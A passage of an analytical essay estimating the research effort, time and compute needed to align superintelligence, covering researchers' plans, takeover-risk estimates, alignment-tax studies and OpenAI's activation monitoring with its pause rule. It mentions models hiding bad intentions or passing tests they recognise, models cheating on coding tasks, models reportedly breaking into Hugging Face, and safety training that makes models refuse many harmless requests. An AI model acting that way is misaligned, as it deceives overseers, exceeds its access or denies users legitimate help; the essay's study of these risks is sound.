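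Others think the important threshold is still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in the same article that researchers were working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger argues that the misaligned models seen so far have been easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. Success with those models is weak evidence about later ones that hide their intentions better. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point that one part of a problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving nine of ten subproblems might be most of the work or hardly any of it.

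The table's last column also assumes that researchers would know if they had succeeded, but in alignment they might not. The 2024 follow-up argues that the resources needed for checking rise steeply with difficulty, and that at the hardest levels even realistic simulations and interpretability tools could give false reassurance. In that case, the formula gives the chance that a solution exists by some date, which is higher than the chance that anyone can justifiably rely on it.

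Unequal effort is less of a problem for the model, because logarithms shrink errors. If the average researcher is twice as productive as assumed, the estimate rises by one doubling, or 7.5 points. But if only a tenth of the work counted as alignment bears on the problem that turns out to be decisive, the estimate falls by 25 points. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested a similarly large discount in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought that research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because early researchers might choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools would make easy.

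### Adding a deadline

When a problem has no deadline, the benefit of extra research is that the solution arrives sooner. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses nuclear fusion as an example. Suppose the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, and there is a 50% chance of finding one by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then has an expected benefit of about $22. If the research is slow, fusion arrives late but is still useful.

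An alignment method is useful only if it arrives before an uncontrollable superintelligence does, so the yearly rate of effort matters as well as the total. Suppose alignment takes 100,000 researcher-years and people have already done 10,000, about the middle of the wide range that *How hard a problem is alignment* gives for the work so far. Finishing the rest in twenty years would take an average of 4,500 full-time researchers, and finishing it in five would take 18,000. The growth curve fitted to the 2025 headcount implies that the field has about 750 technical researchers now. If it keeps growing at 21% a year, the remaining work would take about 17 years. At 40% growth, it would take about 12.

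These calculations treat 18,000 people working for five years as equal to 4,500 people for twenty. Ord doubted this, because some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but Ord was unsure how much it mattered, since the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

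Ord also argued that if specific research is worth more later, early effort should go into things that keep their value, such as training people, choosing a better direction and attracting newcomers. He thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. In 2014, when a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, there seemed to be time for that. A deadline three years away leaves little time for new recruits to do that work.

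Nobody knows the deadline either, and Cotton-Barratt persuaded Ord that this is a reason to do more direct research early. If AI arrives soon, less research will have taken place by then, so each extra unit is worth more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt compared extra work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with extra work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. The comparison multiplies three ratios, for which colleagues at the institute supplied estimates:

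- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario.
- The late scenario would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying these median answers gives about 3.3, so extra work on the less likely, early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite extreme, in which all future work grows out of present work, and found that extra work on the late scenario was worth about 50% more. The individual estimates also varied enough to reverse the result. The calculation supports some hedging towards early deadlines but doesn't determine how much.

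The deadline is still very uncertain. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. If a field's yearly effort grows at a steady rate, its total effort grows at the same rate, so under the logarithmic model its chance of success rises by the same amount each year. With the illustrative range and 21% growth, the chance would rise by about 2 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 6 points in three years and 25 by 2038. The field couldn't keep growing at that rate for a century because it would run out of people.

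### The ratio or the amount?

The last two sections of that calculation treated the deadline as fixed from outside, but AI companies bring it closer through their own capabilities research. That changes which number one should watch. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives after K units of capabilities effort, and that the world supplies k units a year. It then arrives in K ÷ k years. If alignment researchers supply a units a year, they will have done a × K ÷ k units by that time, and they need D. They finish in time if

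a ÷ k > D ÷ K

The left side is the ratio of alignment effort to capabilities effort. If the world doubles both, AI arrives in half the time and the alignment work is no further along when it does. With the same illustrative prior for D, doubling the ratio adds 7.5 points, whether alignment effort doubles or capabilities effort halves. Suppose companies that together put 5 units into alignment and 45 into capabilities move 5 units from capabilities to alignment. The ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:4, which is 2.25 times as high and adds 8.8 points.

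This applies to the whole industry, so one company's ratio can be misleading. If a company does a tenth of the world's capabilities research and cuts it by half, its own ratio doubles, but the world total falls by only 5%, which adds about 0.6 points. Doubling its alignment research instead would add about 1 point, if that research is a tenth of the world's total and the company shares its results.

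The absolute amount is the right measure when the decision-makers have little or no influence on the deadline. The UK's Alignment Project and a charity choosing between grants are both in this position. Their money adds to the world's alignment effort without speeding up capabilities much, and its value depends on how much alignment work everyone else will have done by the deadline. The absolute amount also matters for a company whose compute grows fourfold while its alignment effort stays constant. Alignment's share shrinks, but the same experiments still get done. The smaller share does no harm if a rival sets the deadline. If the whole industry grows this way and capabilities arrive four times as fast, the loss is two doublings of alignment effort, or 15 points.

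Work that advances both alignment and capabilities, such as RLHF, can still raise the ratio of alignment to capabilities. Starting from 5 units of alignment and 45 of capabilities, a project that adds one unit to each raises the ratio by about 17%. The ratio would fall only if the project added more than nine units of capabilities for each unit of alignment. This calculation assumes that the alignment half of the project is useful for aligning superintelligence, which people who dispute the value of RLHF doubt.

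Comparing budgets is only a proxy for comparing results. Martin describes alignment as keeping the best available techniques ahead of what the newest models require. In 2023 he put both the techniques and the requirements between levels 2 and 3, and thought the next model might need level 5. A jump like that could leave alignment behind even if its budget had kept pace with that of capabilities research. The two kinds of research also depend on each other. Anthropic argues that some safety methods work only on large models and that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. If that is right, researchers can't do all the alignment work in advance, and slowing capabilities research once such models exist gives them more useful time than slowing it years earlier.

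## What have researchers said alignment would take?

Researchers seldom estimate how many researcher-years aligning superintelligence would take. They usually give deadlines, shares of a budget or lengths of delay instead, and their answers range from a few months to never, if developers keep using today's methods. OpenAI's answer in 2023 was four years.

### Four years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, promised it 20% of the company's compute, and gave it until mid-2027 to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, defended the deadline in two interviews that summer. In August he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that nobody knew how much time there was. Four years was a compromise between getting ahead of fast AI progress and setting a target the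 team could meet, and wasn't based on an estimate of the work.

Leike explained the schedule in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a skilled human. It planned to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026, leaving a year for it to help align superintelligence. Leike expected nearly all the work after the first two years to be engineering, so people had about two years to do the research that nobody yet knew how to do.

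Leike thought this was feasible mainly because people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence by themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know how to do that, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. But he thought aligning the next generation of models was much easier, and that each generation could help align its successor. He also argued that judging research is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI systems doing work they couldn't do themselves. And OpenAI could accept a high alignment tax on an automated researcher, because the system wouldn't have to compete for customers. Leike called alignment "very tractable" and thought the plan was "pretty likely going to work".

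These are good reasons to try the plan, but they don't show that it would take four years rather than eight or fifteen. Leike said in the same interviews that no existing method was ready to run at scale, that GPT-4 wasn't smart enough to be much use for alignment research, and that he didn't know what a solution for superintelligence would look like. He also said that if models improved slowly, the project would take longer but the problem would be less urgent, and that rapid improvement might leave the team less than four years.

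The goal also covered only how to align a system with a given set of human values. Leike treated the choice of values as a separate question. The goal left out making OpenAI's existing models behave well, which was the responsibility of other teams at the company. Leike thought that job took more than a hundred people, and perhaps several hundred.

### Months or a decade

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes four levels of political will, or how much time and effort the world is willing to give to alignment. For each level, he estimates the chance that misaligned AI systems take over from humans.

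| Plan | Who acts, and how | Time for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race, and invest massively in safety and security | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government treats its companies' lead as a top national security priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company willingly spends its own lead on safety | Much of a lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
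| D | The leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously, but 10 to 30 employees do, and they get about 3% of its compute | Little or none | 45% |

Plan D is close to the present situation, judging by Anthropic's sample week, when all of its safety work used 6% of its AI research compute.

The biggest drop in Greenblatt's risk estimates, 25 percentage points, is between Plans D and C. Moving from D to C needs no treaty or new law, only a leading company that is prepared to use its lead. More time brings smaller gains. If Plan C typically allows five months for safety and Plan B two years, Plan B gives about five times as long, and the risk falls by 7 points. Going from two years to ten is another fivefold increase, and the risk falls by 6 points. Each doubling of the time therefore lowers the risk by about 3 points, which looks a lot like logarithmic returns. The match may be a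 coincidence, since the plans also differ in money, security and government involvement.

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, once thought that solving misalignment would take a brilliant fundamental insight. He now thinks that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems especially hard, would probably remove most of the problem. Over the same period, he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

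An informal poll offers a little evidence about that appetite. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios, recently asked for a show of hands from about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), he asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop AI more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which means the company would spend one month on safety. A show of hands is a poor survey, but these people know the companies well, and they expected something between Plan C and Plan D.

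Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have since worked with four co-authors on a detailed version of Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the timetable. The two governments agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, though companies can keep running the ones they have. From 2030 an international consortium holds AI at roughly the level of the best human experts, and all AI research becomes public. Researchers spend 2035 to 2039 perfecting ways to train reliably honest AI and to check that they have succeeded, and governments let AI advance further only after that.

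The delay is ten years, but the stage devoted to finishing alignment lasts about five, only slightly longer than OpenAI's four-year schedule. The AI Futures Project expects researchers to work in much better conditions than OpenAI had. By 2035 they would have had years to study and use expert-level AI, with no competitor about to overtake them.

Greenblatt has also become less confident in Plan A. He estimates the risk of takeover at about 19% under the *AI 2040* version, against 45% under Plan D, and thinks reaching 7% would require a nearly ideal version. In 2025 he thought a ten-year agreement would remove about 84% of Plan D's risk, and he now thinks it would remove about 58%. All of these numbers are one researcher's judgement, with no past cases to check them against.

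### A third of the budget

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the best-known funding proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning.

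The paper gives clear reasons for spending far more on safety. Companies are racing to build systems that act autonomously, a loss of control could be irreversible, and training bigger models won't by itself solve some of the technical problems. The paper estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. But these reasons would support spending a quarter or a half of the budget just as well as a third. The paper justifies a third only by saying it would be comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. If the budget covered only safety and capabilities, a third for safety would be half as much as the spending on capabilities.

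One can work backwards to find what would justify a third. Suppose that doubling safety spending is always worth S to society, and that doubling capabilities spending is always worth C. If s is safety's share of a fixed budget, the total value is then proportional to

S × ln(s) + C × ln(1 − s)

which is highest when

s = S ÷ (S + C)

Someone who thinks doubling safety research is worth half as much as doubling capabilities research should want safety to get a third of the total. Someone who values the two doublings equally should want half. A 6% share makes sense only if doubling capabilities research is worth about 16 times as much as doubling safety research. That may be true for a company's shareholders, but few people who take the risks seriously would say it is true for society as a whole.

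Under the proposal, if safety's share rises from 6% to a third, safety research grows more than fivefold while capabilities research shrinks by only 29%. If the whole industry did this, the ratio of safety to capabilities research would rise nearly eightfold. With the illustrative range of 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years, this change would add about 22 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment in time, as long as alignment research grows in step with the rest of safety work.

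A third of Anthropic's research compute, estimated at $11.9 billion a year, would be about $4 billion, while safety work may now get roughly $700 million. It is uncertain whether researchers could use that much well. "Safety and ethical use" is also broad enough that a company could get closer to a third just by counting RLHF toward it.

AI researchers in general also want more safety research, though surveys haven't established how much more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it did then, and offered five answers from "much less" to "much more". About 70% chose "more" or "much more", up from 49% of 352 respondents in the 2016 survey and 69% of 738 in the 2022 survey.

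The question covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone worried about biased hiring software could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The survey dates from autumn 2023, and safety's share of papers at the main conferences has risen more than fivefold since then, so some of the 70% may now be satisfied.

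Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment itself. About 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. They may have thought there was plenty of time. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and people who now expect this much sooner have less reason to put off the work.

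### Is any budget enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no realistic increase in alignment spending would make superintelligence safe on anything like the current schedule. In their view, developers can't choose exactly what an AI system will want, or find out by inspecting it, because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour that seems right in the situations that come up during training. A system can behave well in all of them and still have goals that would lead it to act very differently once it is powerful enough to have new options.

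Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers can test weak systems as often as they like. But they argue that the first system able to overpower humanity will face a situation that no earlier system has faced, and that if its developers have made a mistake, they won't get another try. The book compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch, and they lose some even though they understand the physics far better than anyone understands AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

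In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. On this view, alignment is possible, but researchers lack the knowledge to achieve it, and spending more on existing methods won't produce that knowledge in time.

The main dispute is whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. The good behaviour of current models can't settle it, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weak systems to behave well. *AI 2040* expresses much of the same alarm but says researchers could learn a lot from expert-level AI if governments held it at that level for years. A ten-year delay is extremely valuable if that is right, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, researchers could spend it becoming very good at aligning systems that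 were never the main danger.

Evan Hubinger is less pessimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted from a document for his Anthropic colleagues, he calls most current language models pretty well aligned. He says it would be a close call whether to trust the values of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, or those of a typical human, if each had the chance to reflect and learn more. He is still very worried about future models. He uses a graph by Chris Olah, an Anthropic founder, that ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial, through making steam engines safe, the Apollo programme and settling P versus NP (an unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible.

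Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than developing the steam engine was, and that developers should manage it, if they only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he sees little evidence against it being as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers haven't yet had to align systems whose work they can't check. He wants them to prepare by running more experiments like his with a deliberately deceptive Claude.

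A 2025 proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes one form steady empirical work could take. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They would repeat this until the model seemed well aligned. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

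Nobody can estimate in advance the effort and compute this procedure will take, because nobody knows how many rounds it will need. It also has a weakness that Leike described to 80,000 Hours in 2023, when he said developers must keep the methods they use to train a model separate from those they use to check it. A team that retrains until its audits find nothing may end up with an aligned model, or with one whose faults those audits miss. Each time an audit prompts retraining, it becomes slightly weaker evidence for the next round, so the team keeps needing new tests.

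Paul Christiano gave a more urgent assessment in November 2026. He helped invent RLHF, led alignment at OpenAI before Leike, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He expects better feedback and fixes for cheating on training tasks to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AI systems will work out the rest while rapidly improving themselves. Leike's 2023 plan also relied on AI to finish the work, but set aside a year for it. Its mid-2027 deadline is now about seven months away.

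Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply a risk of roughly 30% if superintelligence arrives that soon. He thinks the risk is higher still if companies take no precautions that significantly slow them down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* gives his estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can.

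Christiano wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better methods for building AI, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, rather than for a fixed number of years. Otherwise, a company that paused to work on alignment could lose its most dangerous system to a thief who wouldn't pause. If Christiano is right, money spent on security also helps with alignment, because a company needs that security to use its lead safely.

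### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Quantity | Who and when | Amount | What it is meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Leike, 2023 | 4 years | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, with help from AI |
| Time | Greenblatt's Plan C, 2025 | Much of a 2 to 9 month lead | Takeover risk of 20% |
| Time | Greenblatt's Plan A, 2025 | About 10 years | Takeover risk of 7% (about 19% in his 2026 estimate) |
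| Time | Christiano, 2026 | A pause until security is good enough | Make it possible to slow down later |
| Time | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No realistic amount with current methods | Survive the first superintelligence |
| People | Greenblatt's Plan D, 2025 | 10 to 30 at the leading company | Takeover risk of 45% |
| People | Hubinger, 2025 | A steam engine or an Apollo programme | Align systems that people can't check directly |
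| Share of budget | Greenblatt's Plan D, 2025 | About 3% of compute | Takeover risk of 45% |
| Share of budget | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third of AI research and development | Safety and ethical use |
| Share of budget | Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | More than at the time (70% of them) | Reduce AI risks of all kinds |

Much of the spread comes from how hard people think the problem is. Rough person-year estimates in *How hard a problem is alignment* imply that finishing in the four years OpenAI allowed would take about 5,000 full-time researchers if alignment is as hard as the steam engine was, and 875,000 if it is as hard as the Apollo program. Hubinger takes both possibilities seriously, so his uncertainty alone covers a factor of 175. Vague terms such as "safety and ethical use" add less to the spread, since the amount would change only threefold if alignment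 were a third of a safety budget instead of all of it.

The rest of the difference between estimates comes mostly from how sure people want to be of avoiding a takeover. Greenblatt's plans show this well because he made all the estimates himself, with the same beliefs about difficulty. By his estimates, someone who would accept a 20% risk of takeover needs about five months of a company's lead, while someone who insists on 7% needs about ten years, or 24 times as long.

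Stricter standards of proof can multiply the work in a similar way. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. They therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show a rate below one in a million. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the tests, and a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass all 3 million.

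For this reason, Leike told AXRP that superintelligence would require much more confidence than a set of experiments can give. He hoped for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, but didn't know whether it was possible. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation, thinks that full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. In Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving says that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. A company could therefore say that it is nearly ready if it requires only a plausible plan, but could have most of the work ahead of it if it requires strong evidence.

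The last part of that evidence could be the most expensive to get. Leike described a company with a model that is probably aligned, though a few experts still have doubts. In his deliberately extravagant example, releasing the model would earn $1 billion a week. The company waits a week, the experts' tests are inconclusive, and they ask for more time. Ten such weeks would cost $10 billion in lost revenue, about 14 times what Anthropic may now spend on safety compute in a year. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring alignment before a company reaches that point.

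## What does it cost to apply alignment to a model?

Even when a company knows how to align a model, doing so can make the model perform worse. Measurements of this "alignment tax" range from a slight gain in performance to a loss of two-thirds of a model's score on reasoning tests.

### Lost performance, development and delay

The idea that alignment takes extra resources began as a claim about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned AI would need extra code and testing, and that its developers couldn't always do things the fastest way. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He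 argued mostly by analogy, noting for example that NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line.

According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano described two approaches to the tax in a 2020 talk. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and the other is to do research that reduces it.

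Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the cost into lost performance, development cost and delay before release. He proposed measuring lost performance in compute. If an aligned model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, it needs twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one attempt at the rest, it uses

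0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

times as much compute, so the tax is 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a reader corrected the sum.)

Development cost includes researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who judge a model's answers. Leike thought most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a large model.

The delay is the time from the end of pretraining until a model is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, this took about nine months. By 2022 OpenAI could do it in about three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike warned that speeding up the same process wouldn't help with future models whose work people struggle to judge, since those would need new methods.

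### Why competitors care about 10%

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. Businesses that build on a company's model can easily switch suppliers, and over time many would leave for one that was 10% cheaper. His example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with safety limits strict enough to block some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer limits and spread more widely, though Leike acknowledged that they differed in other ways.

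A company without rivals would also dislike the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay means lost sales. But it could accept the tax without losing its market to a company that avoided it.

Competition matters much less for a model that a company uses only for alignment research. Suppose an automated researcher with no performance tax could do the research needed to align a new model for 1% of that model's development budget. With a tax of 1,000%, it would need 11 times the compute, and the research would cost 11% of the budget. Leike thought a tax that large could be acceptable, as long as it didn't compound from one generation of models to the next.

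### InstructGPT and the 2% figure

The best-known early measurement was encouraging, because alignment training took far less compute than pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, training on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60.

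60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

(60 + 4.9) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

These figures leave out experiments and most of the human work. The 60 petaflop/s-days would cost about $29,000 on H100s at $2 an hour if the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, which is within the 5% to 20% range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning. OpenAI also hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and $29,000 divided among them would be about $725 each. Leike roughly guessed that all of InstructGPT's development cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3's.

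RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse on some public tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Even so, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

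The 2% figure no longer reflects how companies train models. In 2022, training after pretraining was mostly about getting a model to do what people asked, so comparing its compute with that of pretraining gave a fair idea of how much compute alignment took. Since then, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, leading developers have shifted from scaling up pretraining to using large amounts of reinforcement learning. Much of this is meant to improve capabilities, such as solving harder programming problems.

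Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, is an extreme case. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's later training used more compute than pretraining its base model did. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was all pretraining, dividing later training compute by pretraining compute, as for InstructGPT, would give 85 ÷ 15, or about 570%. Nearly all of that later compute would have gone into making the model better at programming.

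### What safety training does to reasoning

Some of the largest measured losses come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has a long chain of reasoning before the response. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500), and counted how many of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

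| s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model that other researchers had built it from, which averaged 40.8%. Training took little compute, at most about two chip-hours per run (10 to 15 minutes on eight chips), so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

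The averages make the SafeChain result look more certain than it is. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three questions, which account for nearly half of the 7-point fall in the average. Results also varied between models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain, but it still gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful questions, down from 51%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and became no safer.

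Tiansheng Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers add safety training after reasoning training. Huang later co-wrote *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which showed that a good part of the loss came from the training data. The team suspected that imitating another model's reasoning harms a model, so they had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal data cut the average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data, the average fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where it raised the reasoning average from 40.7% to 44.1%.

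Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure instead. At each step, their program works out which adjustment to the model would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. Call these directions s and r. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the program removes the part of s that works against r:

corrected s = s − (s·r ÷ |r|²) × r

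The corrected safety step no longer harms reasoning much. The average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for a model with 14 billion parameters and fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion. But the smaller model's score on one of the two programming tests dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%.

Safety training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested them on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The original model refused 4.7% of these prompts. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training also included harmless examples. Judging by the matching safety scores, the good reasoning results for the 7-billion-parameter model belong to the version that refused 47.7%. A model can therefore keep its mathematical ability and still become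 much less useful for harmless questions like these.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that existing remedies reduced the performance loss from alignment but left a slight one. An OpenAI experiment has since done better. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of compute on only the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks.

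Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the model also became more capable. Its GPQA score rose from 71.5% to 76.2%, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Its gains in mathematics and instruction following could have been due to chance. None of these tests showed a loss of performance. The compute would otherwise have gone to the displaced 5% of data, so the model missed whatever it would have learned from that data. However, refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

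These studies don't give a single figure for the alignment tax on current models. Most of the academic experiments used small models and defined safety narrowly, as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tested a broader set of behaviours in a more realistic training run, but it was evaluating its own method. The comparison suggests that a model loses less capability when alignment is mixed into its main training than when a brief round of refusal training is added at the end. Sun and colleagues found some direct support for this. When they left the reasoning problems out of the mix, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the same programming test fell by a further 3.6 points.

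### Monitoring adds 20% to what it covers

Monitoring uses compute whenever the model runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face and an unreleased model called Astra had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

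OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference compute is what a model uses to produce output, including its many attempts at each task during reinforcement learning. Monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model uses tools. For Astra, it is compulsory for all tool use.

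The cost to the whole company depends on how much of its compute the system covers:

company-wide overhead = 0.2 × share of compute covered

| Share of compute covered | Addition to the company's total compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% |

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share its monitoring covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For scale, 6% of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on rented compute in 2025 would be $960 million. OpenAI said the cost came from internal research and that it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

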